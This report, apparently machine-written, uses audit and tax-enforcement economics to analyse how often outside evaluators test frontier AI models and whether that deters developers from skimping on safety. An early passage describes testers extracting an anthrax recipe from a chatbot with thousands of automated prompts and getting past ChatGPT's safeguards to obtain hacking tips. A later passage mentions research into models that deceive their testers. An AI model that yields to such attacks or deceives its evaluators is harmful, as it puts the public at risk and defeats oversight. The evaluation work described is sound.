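# How often AI models are tested and how developers behave when evaluators are few

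## Who tests frontier AI models, and how little can they test?

In pre-deployment testing, people who do not work for an AI model's developer test the model before its public release. They test frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose systems, made by a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An evaluator is any outside body, public or private, that tests these models or checks a developer's safety practices. There are few evaluators, and most are small. It is an open question how often they would have to test before developers took more care, though tax collectors and factory inspectors have faced versions of this question for decades.

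Much of the work consists of attacking the model. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star, describes a session in May 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body. A reporter watched four experts try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but the testers used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and eventually got a list of materials and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and get hacking tips. The testers pass such findings to the developer, who tries to fix the fault and reports back.

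A test like this can serve two purposes. It can find a fault while the developer still has time to repair it. It can also make the developer more careful with models that no outsider ever examines, because a company that may face a test has a reason to do the safety work beforehand. Economists use the term general deterrence for the extra care taken by every firm that an inspector might visit. An evaluator looking for faults should test models that are likely to have them, and loses little by skipping one that looks safe. But deterrence requires testing some safe-looking models as well, since a company that knows it won't be tested has no reason to prepare. Deterrence also requires a penalty, whereas finding faults can be useful without one if the developer wants to fix what the testers find.

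Most of what evaluators publish about their own results concerns faults. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), writing as head of UK AISI, reported dozens of vulnerabilities from joint biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic alone. This is good evidence that the tests find faults, but it is no evidence of how a developer behaves when it expects no test.

### Share, depth and timing

The frequency of testing has three parts: the share of releases that an evaluator tests, the depth of each test, and its timing.

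An audit is any outside check of whether a firm did what it was supposed to do, and testing a model is one kind. The audit probability, *a*, is the chance that a given tax return, plant or model release is audited. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance that an audit finds a shortfall that exists, and it depends on how deep the audit goes. In an invented example, developers make 24 major releases a year and the evaluator has enough staff to test six, so *a* is 0.25. Each test has a 0.4 chance of exposing skimped safety work, so a developer who skimps on one release has a one-in-ten chance of being caught (0.25 × 0.4). If the evaluator spreads the same staff over twelve releases, *a* doubles to 0.5. But if the thinner tests catch only half as much, *d* falls to 0.2 and the chance of being caught is still one in ten, so a developer weighing that risk has no new reason to stop skimping.

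How much is lost by testing less thoroughly will vary with the risk, but UK AISI thinks the loss is serious for tests of hacking ability. In July 2026 it warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The expense comes from computing power, since a model may fail at an attack when given little of it and succeed when given more. How deeply evaluators can test a model also depends on what its developer lets them see. The Star reports that UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, while the institute says it has "privileged access" to developers' approaches. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the access excludes training details or differs between companies.

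The timing of a test determines what anyone can still do about the result. If a test finds a serious fault just before launch, the developer must either delay the launch or release the model with the fault. A finding after release comes too late for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. It also matters whether the developer knows in advance when a test will happen.

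### The evaluators in late 2026

The Star reports that UK AISI has roughly 100 employees, while the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff. It reports funding of £66 million a financial year. The annual report of DSIT, the British technology ministry, lists £240 million for it within a research settlement for 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. Money may not be the tightest limit. Pay is capped at £145,000 outside the senior leadership, and many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there.

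Beaumont reported that UK AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, after about two years of testing, or about fifteen a year. The institute tests models both before and after launch, so the count may include some tested only after launch, and it doesn't show how thoroughly each model was tested. Not all of the staff test releases, because the institute also researches alignment, the control of misbehaving systems and how AI sways people's opinions. Fifteen may be most of the year's flagship models, but it is a small share of releases if every update, smaller variant and openly downloadable model counts.

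The smaller American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to a note on NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In autumn 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

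The US centre's annual budget has been reported as both $10 million and about $15 million. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026, gives the lower figure, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, gives the higher one and describes the British institute as having almost six times as much. Both figures are right, because the $10 million is the regular annual appropriation and Transformer added half of a $10 million loan that the centre draws over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects. At the exchange rate of spring 2026, UK AISI's £66 million comes to about $88 million, which is just under six times $15 million and nearly nine times $10 million. Using the £60 million average instead gives almost exactly the AP's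 ratio of eight to one. The lower figure is the better guide to what the centre can count on, since the loan runs out.

Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as the US centre. If the British total is about 100, the US centre has around thirty people, or somewhat more if the British total is larger. They are well regarded and can draw on people elsewhere in government, since the centre chairs a testing taskforce that drew on more than ten federal agencies as of May 2026. Even so, thirty people is very few for a country whose companies build most frontier models.

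In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer linked his removal in part to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to a July report (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had more recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its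 own offices.

The centre kept testing models through all this, at least as of July. But outsiders can no longer use published reports to count its tests or judge their depth, and developers can't use them to predict how closely their next model will be examined. There is little other public evidence of the centre's work. Transformer noted that the safety documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by the American centre.

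The EU's evaluator is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission counted more than 125 staff there in 2025, but these include lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office also promotes AI. Around ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up institutes modelled on Britain's.

Private evaluators test models by agreement with developers or governments. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research, which began in London, looks for models that deceive the people using or testing them. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that the ecosystem that produced Apollo and the firm Faculty has created 12,500 British jobs. That number includes jobs at companies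 that check all sorts of AI products, so it is a poor guide to how many people could test a frontier model.

### Who can demand a model, stop a release or impose a fine

The threat of a bad test result deters a developer from cutting corners only if the developer would lose more from that result than it gained. The gain, *g*, is what a firm saves or earns by doing less safety work on a release, for instance by launching a few weeks ahead of a competitor. The sanction, *S*, is everything the firm loses if someone catches it, including fines, delay, lost sales, reputation, and the gain itself if the firm has to give that up. In the invented case, *g* is $20 million and *S* is $100 million. Real values are much harder to determine, and the law sets only part of *S*.

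In the United States, no federal evaluator can demand access to a model. Testing has relied on voluntary agreements since the Biden administration, and neither developers nor other federal agencies have a legal duty to act on the centre's findings. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, keeps testing voluntary. The National Security Agency (NSA) builds a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and its director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to "trusted partners". These are companies that get a model early. An earlier draft of the order had 90 days, according to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White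 House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

Thirty days is a maximum, and the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the scheme. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how much institutional machinery it sets up. Outsiders will find it difficult to judge how that machinery works in practice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration has declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

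Washington can stop a model even though testing is voluntary. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The testing centre played little part in either decision. According to Transformer, it seems to have examined Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, but a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders decided the outcome. American developers could therefore face a large sanction, but it does not depend reliably on how well they did their safety work, so they have little reason to do that work better.

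UK AISI has no such leverage. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment. The lack of statutory access had already been exposed in September, when, according to Politico, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. UK AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Unlike a tax authority, which chooses whom to audit, UK AISI can choose only among the models that developers, and now the American government, let it see, so its audit probability depends partly on their decisions.

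The European Commission is in a stronger position. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for refusing access. But the Act does not set up routine testing before each release. The Commission evaluates a model when it has reason to doubt compliance or suspect a serious risk, so it is unclear how likely a provider is to face these severe penalties.

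California and New York also regulate frontier models, but with far smaller penalties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 caps them at $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, under the terms Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025, allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws mainly concern publishing safety plans and reporting incidents truthfully, and neither requires developers to give a model to an outside tester. A $1 million fine would be a minor business expense compared with the hypothetical $20 million gain, although a public finding of wrongdoing could cost a company more than the fine.

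The version of the AI Security and Innovation Act that a House committee considered in June 2026 would write the testing centre into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three larger proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model's release. Another, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies. None of these bills had become law by 4 December 2026, so an American developer could still refuse federal testing without breaking federal law.

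## When does a rare check make a firm comply?

The European Commission can impose heavy penalties on AI developers but might rarely do so, while California can impose only light ones. Economists compare such threats by multiplying the size of each penalty by the chance of incurring it. The method goes back to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker explained crime without theories of criminal character, assuming that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. He meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, and it applies easily to firms.

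### The compliance rule

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to skimp on the safety work for one release. Skimping brings a gain of *g*, but with probability *a* × *d* an evaluator exposes it and the developer loses *S*. Its average profit from skimping is therefore *g* − *a* × *d* × *S*. A risk-neutral developer, meaning one that looks only at average profit, does the safety work when

*a* × *d* × *S* ≥ *g*, or equivalently *a* ≥ *g* / (*d* × *S*).

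In the invented example, *g* is $20 million, *S* is $100 million and *d* is 0.4, so *a* must be at least 20 / (0.4 × 100) = 0.5, which means testing twelve of the year's 24 releases. If the evaluator has staff for only six tests, the developer's average loss from skimping is $10 million, half of what it gains, so it skimps. If deeper tests raised *d* to 0.8, six a year would be enough, but if *d* fell to 0.2, the evaluator would have to test every release.

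If every developer faces the same numbers, raising *a* from 0.25 to 0.45 has no effect, but at 0.5 they all comply. Real developers differ in how much they stand to gain from skimping. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the gains on the 24 releases range evenly from nothing to $40 million. Six tests a year then deter skimping on the quarter of releases with the least to gain, twelve deter it on half, and each additional test deters it on roughly one more release. Even rare testing can therefore have some effect, but how much depends on how many developers are nearly indifferent between skimping and complying, which outsiders don't know.

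If *S* is too small, no amount of testing will make a developer comply. With a sanction of $15 million, a developer that fell short would still come out $5 million ahead, even if the evaluator tested every release and caught every shortfall. At a detection rate of 0.4, *S* has to be at least $50 million even when the evaluator tests everything. Taking away the developer's $20 million gain on top of a $15 million fine would help, but the total of $35 million is still below that minimum.

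### Taxpayers, and firms that dislike risk

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to income tax in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer decides how much income to hide. Each hidden dollar saves tax at the rate *t*, but with probability *p* the tax authority discovers it and charges a higher rate, θ, which includes the tax due. Sandmo explains in *An Evasive Topic*, a later review of the theory, that the taxpayer hides some income whenever *t* is greater than *p* × θ. This is the compliance rule again, with *t* as the gain, *p* as the chance that an audit takes place and succeeds, and θ as the sanction.

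Critics have objected that the condition would make almost everyone a tax evader. If θ is twice *t*, cheating pays for anyone whose chance of discovery is below one half, and tax authorities audit well under a tenth of returns. Sandmo gives several reasons why people might pay anyway. They may overestimate the chance of an audit. Employers in most Western countries report wages straight to the tax authority, so an employee who hides them will almost certainly fail. Some people would also have a bad conscience or fear disgrace, which works like an extra tax on cheating. Similar motives could keep an AI developer careful even when it would expect to gain by skimping. Firms may not make such calculations, however. In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bérgolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017) found that Uruguayan firms reacted to the mention of audits but not to the stated probabilities.

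The condition *t* > *p* × θ does not depend on risk aversion, a dislike of uncertain outcomes. Even a risk-averse taxpayer will hide a single dollar at favourable odds because the risk is so small. Risk aversion only limits how much more the taxpayer hides. The same applies to a developer that can skimp in small steps, by dropping one evaluation and then perhaps another.

For all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to launch a month early, risk aversion lowers the testing rate that the evaluator needs. Suppose a developer is worth $200 million and values each doubling of its wealth equally, a common way to model risk aversion. With the other numbers unchanged, it would do the safety work once *a* reached about 0.39, instead of 0.5. The difference would almost disappear for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the risk-neutral rule is a fair approximation for the largest developers.

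Attitudes to risk also determine whether raising the chance of punishment or its size deters more. Becker showed that raising either by the same percentage has the same effect on a risk-neutral offender. A larger penalty does more to deter people who dislike risk, while a higher chance of punishment does more to deter people who like risk. A start-up that will fail unless it launches first may act as if it liked risk, because it can't pay a fine larger than its assets.

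In Allingham and Sandmo's original model, the penalty depended on the income hidden, so a higher tax rate made hiding income more profitable but also made taxpayers poorer and less willing to gamble. Shlomo Yitzhaki pointed out in 1974 that if the penalty is instead a multiple of the tax evaded, it rises in step with the tax rate, so a higher rate leads taxpayers who grow more cautious as they get poorer to evade less. Regulators could likewise make a developer's sanction a multiple of its gain. If the sanction were always five times the gain, the invented evaluator would need to test half of all releases no matter how much a race to launch raised *g*.

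Catching offenders costs money, whereas a fine only transfers it. Becker therefore concluded that, with risk-neutral offenders, the cheapest policy is to make punishment very rare and very severe. In the invented example, a $1 billion sanction would lower the necessary testing rate to 0.05, or little more than one release a year, which would appeal to an understaffed evaluator. But Becker also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is harsh. Inspectors may also change their behavior in response to the higher penalty.

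### When the evaluator also chooses

So far we have treated the testing rate as something the authorities simply set. In an inspection game, the inspector decides whether a check is worth making, just as the firm decides whether cheating is worth the risk. The political scientist George Tsebelis used such games in 1989 to argue that harsher penalties need not reduce crime. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) sets out the argument in a simple form.

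Applying it to AI testing requires two more quantities. Let *c* be the cost of a test and *B* the evaluator's benefit from catching a developer that has skimped, which could be public credit, a larger budget or the harm avoided. In the invented example, *c* is $1 million and *B* is $10 million. Because a test exposes only 40% of shortfalls, testing a skimped release is worth $4 million to the evaluator on average, or $3 million after the cost of the test. In that case, the developer gains $20 million but loses $40 million on average.

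| Invented average payoffs | Evaluator tests | Evaluator does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Developer skimps | Developer −$20 million; evaluator +$3 million | Developer +$20 million; evaluator 0 |
| Developer does the safety work | Developer 0; evaluator −$1 million | Developer 0; evaluator 0 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the developer skimps, the evaluator wants to test. If the evaluator tests, the developer prefers to do the work. But then the test wastes $1 million, so the evaluator would rather skip it, and the developer goes back to skimping. A goalkeeper and a penalty taker have the same problem, since either would lose by always choosing the same side.

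The only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, has both of them acting unpredictably. For the developer to be willing to go either way, its gain has to equal its expected loss:

*g* = *a* × *d* × *S*, so *a* = *g* / (*d* × *S*).

For the evaluator to be willing to go either way, the cost of a test has to equal what the test brings in on average. If *q* is the share of releases on which developers skimp, then

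*c* = *q* × *d* × *B*, so *q* = *c* / (*d* × *B*).

In the invented example, *a* is 0.5, as before, and *q* is 1 / (0.4 × 10) = 0.25. The evaluator tests twelve of the 24 releases a year, and developers skimp on six. About three of those six are tested, and the tests catch 1.2 of them on average. Those catches are worth $12 million, which equals the cost of the twelve tests.

The formula for *q* does not include the sanction. If *S* doubles to $200 million, *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 but *q* stays at 0.25, so the evaluator runs half as many tests and developers skimp just as often. This result is known as the paradox of penalties. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, states more generally that each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. Reducing skimping would therefore require changing the evaluator's incentives, by making tests cheaper or catches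 more valuable. Improving detection by raising *d* to 0.8 would halve both skimping and testing.

The paradox assumes that the evaluator can test as much as it wants, which is hardly true of the small bodies that test frontier models. Suppose the invented evaluator can manage only six tests. At a sanction of $100 million, developers skimp on every release, and the evaluator tests as many as it can. If the sanction rises to $250 million, the testing rate needed for deterrence falls to 0.2, which is within the evaluator's capacity, and developers skimp on only a quarter of releases. A larger penalty therefore helps an understaffed evaluator until it no longer needs all of its staff, after which the paradox applies.

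Needless tests may also harm an outside evaluator, because they delay careful developers and use up goodwill, on which UK AISI depends for its access. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, used the inspection game to train two AI models together, one that solves programming problems and one that audits the answers. Their version includes a similar drawback, an extra penalty for the auditor when an audited answer turns out to be sound. If each needless test cost the invented evaluator another $1 million, the share of skimped releases would rise from 0.25 to 0.4. Agarwal and colleagues also found that players who adjust their behaviour gradually need not settle into the equilibrium, which is a reason not to take its exact numbers too seriously.

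### The paradox of penalties in the laboratory

Rauhut and Junker tested the paradox on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half could then steal from one another, while each of the others could pay to inspect one potential thief. A theft brought the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The punishment was 6 points in one half of the 30 rounds and 25 in the other, and the researchers reversed the order for half the groups.

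Perfectly strategic players would have stolen half of the time under either punishment, and inspections would have fallen from 83% to 20% as the punishment rose. In the experiment, the harsher punishment reduced both inspections and thefts. Inspections fell by less than the theory predicts, and thieves responded directly to the punishment. Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment deters because people are not strategic enough to behave as the theory predicts. Punishment may deter AI developers less, since a large company with lawyers and months to plan could act more strategically than a student with a few seconds to decide.

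*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which fines also deterred violations, although theory predicted that they would in its version of the game. Theory can make this prediction if the inspector keeps the fine, because a higher *S* then raises *B* as well, and the share of violators falls.

In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) studied enforcers more closely through an online experiment with 675 people. In each group of three, one person could take money intended for the German Red Cross, and another chose the chance of detection, from 25% to 85%, paying more for a higher chance. The potential taker knew the size of the sanction but not the chance of detection. When a participant had deliberately chosen the sanction, enforcers chose a higher chance of detection if the sanction was larger, the opposite of what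 the paradox implies. But they earned no reward for catching anyone and played only once, so they had less reason than a budget-conscious agency to save money on detection.

The potential takers' beliefs are more relevant to AI testing. A higher sanction did not change how likely they thought detection was. If developers think the same way, a law that raises the maximum fine will not by itself convince them that anyone will test their models.

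### Why an evaluator has to commit itself

In the inspection game, the evaluator decides whether to run each test based on what it expects to gain from that test. Commitment means binding itself in advance to a testing plan, including tests it expects to find nothing. If the hypothetical evaluator committed to testing twelve releases a year, developers would do the safety work on all 24. Without commitment, it still tests twelve at the same cost, but developers skimp on six. Commitment also removes the paradox of penalties. With a sanction of $200 million, a committed evaluator could halve its testing and developers would still do the work.

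The promise is hard to keep. Once all developers comply, the evaluator spends $12 million a year and catches nobody. An official who judges it by its catches will see twelve wasted tests and cut a few, but at eleven tests *a* falls below 0.5 and developers gain by skimping again. Even an evaluator that cares only about safety has this problem, because by the time it decides whether to test a model, the developer has already done the safety work or skipped it. The evaluator can only hope to influence later releases by building a reputation for testing.

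In Michael Graetz, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde's 1986 model of income tax, the tax authority sees each return before deciding whether an audit is worth the cost. Because it can't commit to an audit policy in advance, some taxpayers keep cheating. Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee showed in 1989 that a government can get around this problem by delegating audits to a separate agency and fixing its incentives beforehand. For AI testing, that would mean paying an evaluator for carrying out a set programme of tests, not for the violations it finds.

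The number of violations caught is a poor basis for those incentives, because a low number can mean either that developers are careful or that nobody is checking. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that delegates monitoring and sees only how many offenders its agent detects. When low and high levels of monitoring would produce the same number of detections, the authority can't get the agent to choose the high level. A harsher expected punishment can then weaken deterrence, because it reduces the most monitoring the authority can obtain.

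Pre-deployment testing has an advantage over tax audits because testers often find faults that a careful developer has missed, whereas an audit of an honest tax return usually finds nothing useful. If finding such faults were worth more than $1 million per test in the invented example, the evaluator would keep testing even when no developer skimped, though it would still be tempted to pass over models that look safe.

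### A model of audits for machine unlearning

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analysed commitment for the legal duty to delete personal data on request, as it applies to AI. Deleting the data from storage does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Machine unlearning reduces that influence without retraining the model from scratch, but it makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to do it half-heartedly.

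In their model the company chooses how much of the data's influence to leave behind, a quantity they call ε. A smaller ε means more thorough deletion and a less accurate model. The auditor chooses the number of tests, *m*, each of which costs the same amount. The chance of catching the company is approximately

1 − e<sup>−*m*ε</sup>,

so it rises with the number of tests and with the size of the violation. Two tests at an ε of 0.5 would catch the company about 63% of the time. A company that fails pays a fixed fine and has to delete the data properly. The auditor cares about two things, its income from fines minus the cost of testing, and how thoroughly the company deletes.

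If the auditor keeps the number of tests secret, there is exactly one equilibrium. The company can't react to a plan it can't see, so the auditor weighs only fines against costs, however much it cares about deletion. Higher fines do improve compliance in this version, because they give the auditor more reason to test, but each increase helps less than the last. This is again the case of an inspector who benefits from the fine.

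An auditor that announces the number of tests first and keeps to it does at least as well by its own standards, and usually better, because it could always announce the number it would have chosen in secret. The effect on compliance depends on the auditor's priorities. An auditor that gives enough weight to thorough deletion announces more tests than it would have run in secret, and the company deletes more thoroughly. One that cares mainly about income announces fewer tests, tolerates weaker deletion and collects more in fines at a lower cost. A government that wanted testing to make developers careful would therefore be unwise to fund its evaluator from fines.

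Because larger violations are easier to detect, the auditor may also need fewer tests when the temptation to cheat grows. As people request more deletions, complying reduces the model's accuracy more, and the company commits larger violations. When fines are high and requests are many, these violations become so easy to find that the auditor can test less. Lin and colleagues see a parallel in China, which has steep fines and in 2025 required less frequent audits. But a single comparison between China and the EU is weak support, because the two differ in many other ways.

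In simulations based on a tiny model that recognises handwritten digits, announced auditing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% and the company's by up to 75%, compared with auditing that ignores how the company will respond. Because of that baseline, only part of the improvement comes from the announcement.

Two assumptions would be hard to satisfy in frontier testing. The auditor must know how much accuracy the company loses by complying, but nobody outside a developer knows what it gains by skimping on a release. The tests must also be independent, so that running enough of them will expose almost any violation. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests of the same model may share errors, and ten tests that miss the same violations would reveal little more than one.

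## What happened when tax authorities audited more often?

Tax authorities can test the compliance rule against real behaviour. They deal with enough people to choose at random whom to audit or threaten with an audit. If those people later report very different incomes from everyone else, the audits or threats are the likely reason. Some of these experiments raised the audit probability, *a*, before people acted. Others followed people after an audit to measure specific deterrence, the extra care people take because they have been checked.

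### The promise of a certain audit in Minnesota

In January 1995 the Minnesota Department of Revenue wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers about to file their 1994 returns. It told them that it would closely examine their state and federal returns, contact them about any discrepancies, and might review earlier years if it found irregularities. About 3,450 similar taxpayers got no letter and formed the control group. *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment* (Coleman, 1996) compared how each group's reported income and tax changed from 1993 to 1994.

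Among people with incomes of up to $100,000, who made up 97% of taxpayers, those who got the letter reported $1,131 more income than the control group and paid $87 more state tax, about 6% more in each case. But the sample had a higher share of low earners and risky taxpayers than the population. When Coleman corrected for that, the differences shrank to $573 and $41, which could be due to chance. A more precise measure, the tax still owed at filing, showed a clear increase. There was limited room for a larger increase, since audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, suggested that people who filed returns were already paying 93% of what they owed.

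The threat had far more effect on people who could easily hide income. Those who had business or farm income, and paid estimated tax themselves during the year, paid $186 (almost 10%) more than similar people in the control group. Everyone else paid $36 more. Christian, Slemrod and Blumenthal (2001), in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, found no statistically significant effect on people who could not easily hide income. In the most responsive group, about 1% of taxpayers, payments rose by $736, although Coleman warned that searching the data for such groups tends to exaggerate the effect. Some people in this group sent in extra money before filing, which reduced their risk of a penalty.

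The department also offered 3,448 other taxpayers special help by telephone. The offer had no overall effect on what they paid, though only 14% of them called. This makes it less likely that people who got the audit letter paid more just because the department had given them attention.

Taxpayers with incomes above $100,000 reacted differently. Their incomes vary so much from year to year that Coleman could learn nothing from the averages. A test based on ranks, which limits the influence of a few huge changes, indicated that high earners who got the letter tended to report less than the control group. However, 21% of them declared additions to their income, such as interest on other states' bonds, compared with 13% of the control group, which suggests that some became more careful. Christian and colleagues later analyzed the same experiment and found a clearer effect, with the high earners'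 reported tax falling sharply relative to the control group.

Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), in *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, suggested that these taxpayers saw an audit as a negotiation. Someone who expects the auditor to find everything should report everything. But if the auditor will probably miss some income, and the final bill depends partly on what the taxpayer first declared, it makes sense to declare a low income at first. High earners are also more likely to have professional advisers who can bargain for them.

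A frontier AI developer has more in common with these taxpayers than with a farmer who hides some of his sales. It has lawyers, knows much more about its model than the evaluators do, and discusses the findings with them. If it sees a test as the start of a negotiation, announcing the test could make it disclose less. But the evidence is thin, since the analysis covered only 582 high earners, including the control group.

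### Income that somebody else reports

Denmark's tax authority took part in a larger experiment, covering more than 40,000 people, which Henrik Kleven and four co-authors described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). In the first year the authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen employees in both halves, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

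Danish employers, banks and pension funds send income figures straight to the tax authority, which fills in much of the return before the taxpayer sees it. The audits found almost no evasion in this third-party-reported income but a great deal in income that people declared themselves. Because third parties report most Danish income, evasion was modest overall.

The earlier audits and the letters raised self-reported income, but neither affected income reported by third parties. Letters that promised an audit had more effect than letters that gave a 50% chance of one, as the compliance rule predicts. Mazzolini, Pagani and Santoro (2021) point out in *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers* that the audits had quite a small effect on total reported income, because people could not cheat on most of it.

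The Danish results support Sandmo's point that wage earners report their income honestly even when audits are rare, because their employers report it too. They also mean a low audit rate that works for wage earners could fail badly for the self-employed.

An AI developer's account of its safety work is closer to self-reported income. A cloud provider may know how much computing power a developer used to train a model, but it has no record of how hard the developer looked for dangerous capabilities. An evaluator with independent records of that work could detect some shortfalls without testing the model. Until evaluators have such records, they depend on tests much as the tax authority depends on audits of the self-employed.

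### Large companies and village roads

In *Do IRS Audits Deter Corporate Tax Avoidance?* (2012), Jeffrey Hoopes, Devan Mescall and Jeffrey Pittman compared the share of profits that American public companies paid in tax with their probability of being audited. They estimated that probability from the IRS's audit rates for companies of similar size in each year. The share paid in tax was nearly two percentage points higher when the audit probability was 37% than when it was 19%, which meant that companies paid about 7% more tax.

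In the invented example, the same change would raise the number of tests from between four and five a year to almost nine. The study suggests that large organisations with expert advisers respond to audit rates even when an audit is far from certain. The response is gradual, as expected if companies differ in how much they stand to gain, and it is small for a near doubling of the audit rate. The measured response also includes changes in legal tax avoidance, so it reflects caution more than obedience to the law. That makes it a better guide to AI safety work, much of which is not required by law.

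Audit rates weren't assigned at random, which weakens the study's evidence. Larger companies face more audits and differ from smaller ones in other ways, and tax planning changes over time. The researchers found similar results when they adjusted for size and year in several ways, but such adjustments can't rule out every other explanation.

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) did use random assignment, in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, officials told a random group of villages that auditors would certainly check theirs. After the roads were finished, Olken's engineers dug samples to estimate how much material had been used. He used these estimates and local prices and wages to calculate what each road should have cost, then compared that with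 what the village claimed to have spent.

About 28% of the claimed spending was missing in villages with the usual audit risk, and about 19% in villages that expected to be audited for certain. Raising the audit probability 25-fold therefore removed less than a third of the loss. The auditors often found faulty paperwork but seldom had enough proof of theft to prosecute. In the compliance rule, *a* was 1 but *d* × *S* was still too low to stop everyone. Project officials in the audited villages also gave more jobs to their relatives, apparently replacing theft with favouritism that auditors were less likely to punish. AI developers could make a similar switch by moving safety staff from dangers that evaluators don't test for to those they do test for.

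We can learn little from Minnesota and Indonesia about how many tests would be enough, because audits in both places went straight from rare to certain, and a threshold could lie anywhere in between. The Danish letters that gave a 50% chance of an audit and the American corporate data are closer to what a small evaluator could manage. In both cases, taxpayers responded somewhat even though an audit wasn't certain.

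### How long does one audit last?

If an audit changes behaviour for several years, an authority can cover more people by auditing different people in turn. Jason DeBacker and colleagues studied random IRS audits and, according to Mazzolini and colleagues, found that people reported 7.5% more self-employment income but only 0.4% more wages over the three years after an audit. The improvement then faded. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) found a longer-lasting effect in a British programme of random audits covering more than 53,000 returns. Self-employed people were still reporting more at least five years later, and reported tax was 26% higher four years after the audit.

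People chosen for random audits often know they were picked for research, so they may conclude that their ordinary risk of an audit hasn't changed. To avoid this problem, Mazzolini and colleagues studied ordinary audits in Italy, which the tax agency aims at people it suspects. They compared 16,741 self-employed people and sole proprietors, each audited once, with about 367,000 others of similar age, income, industry and province.

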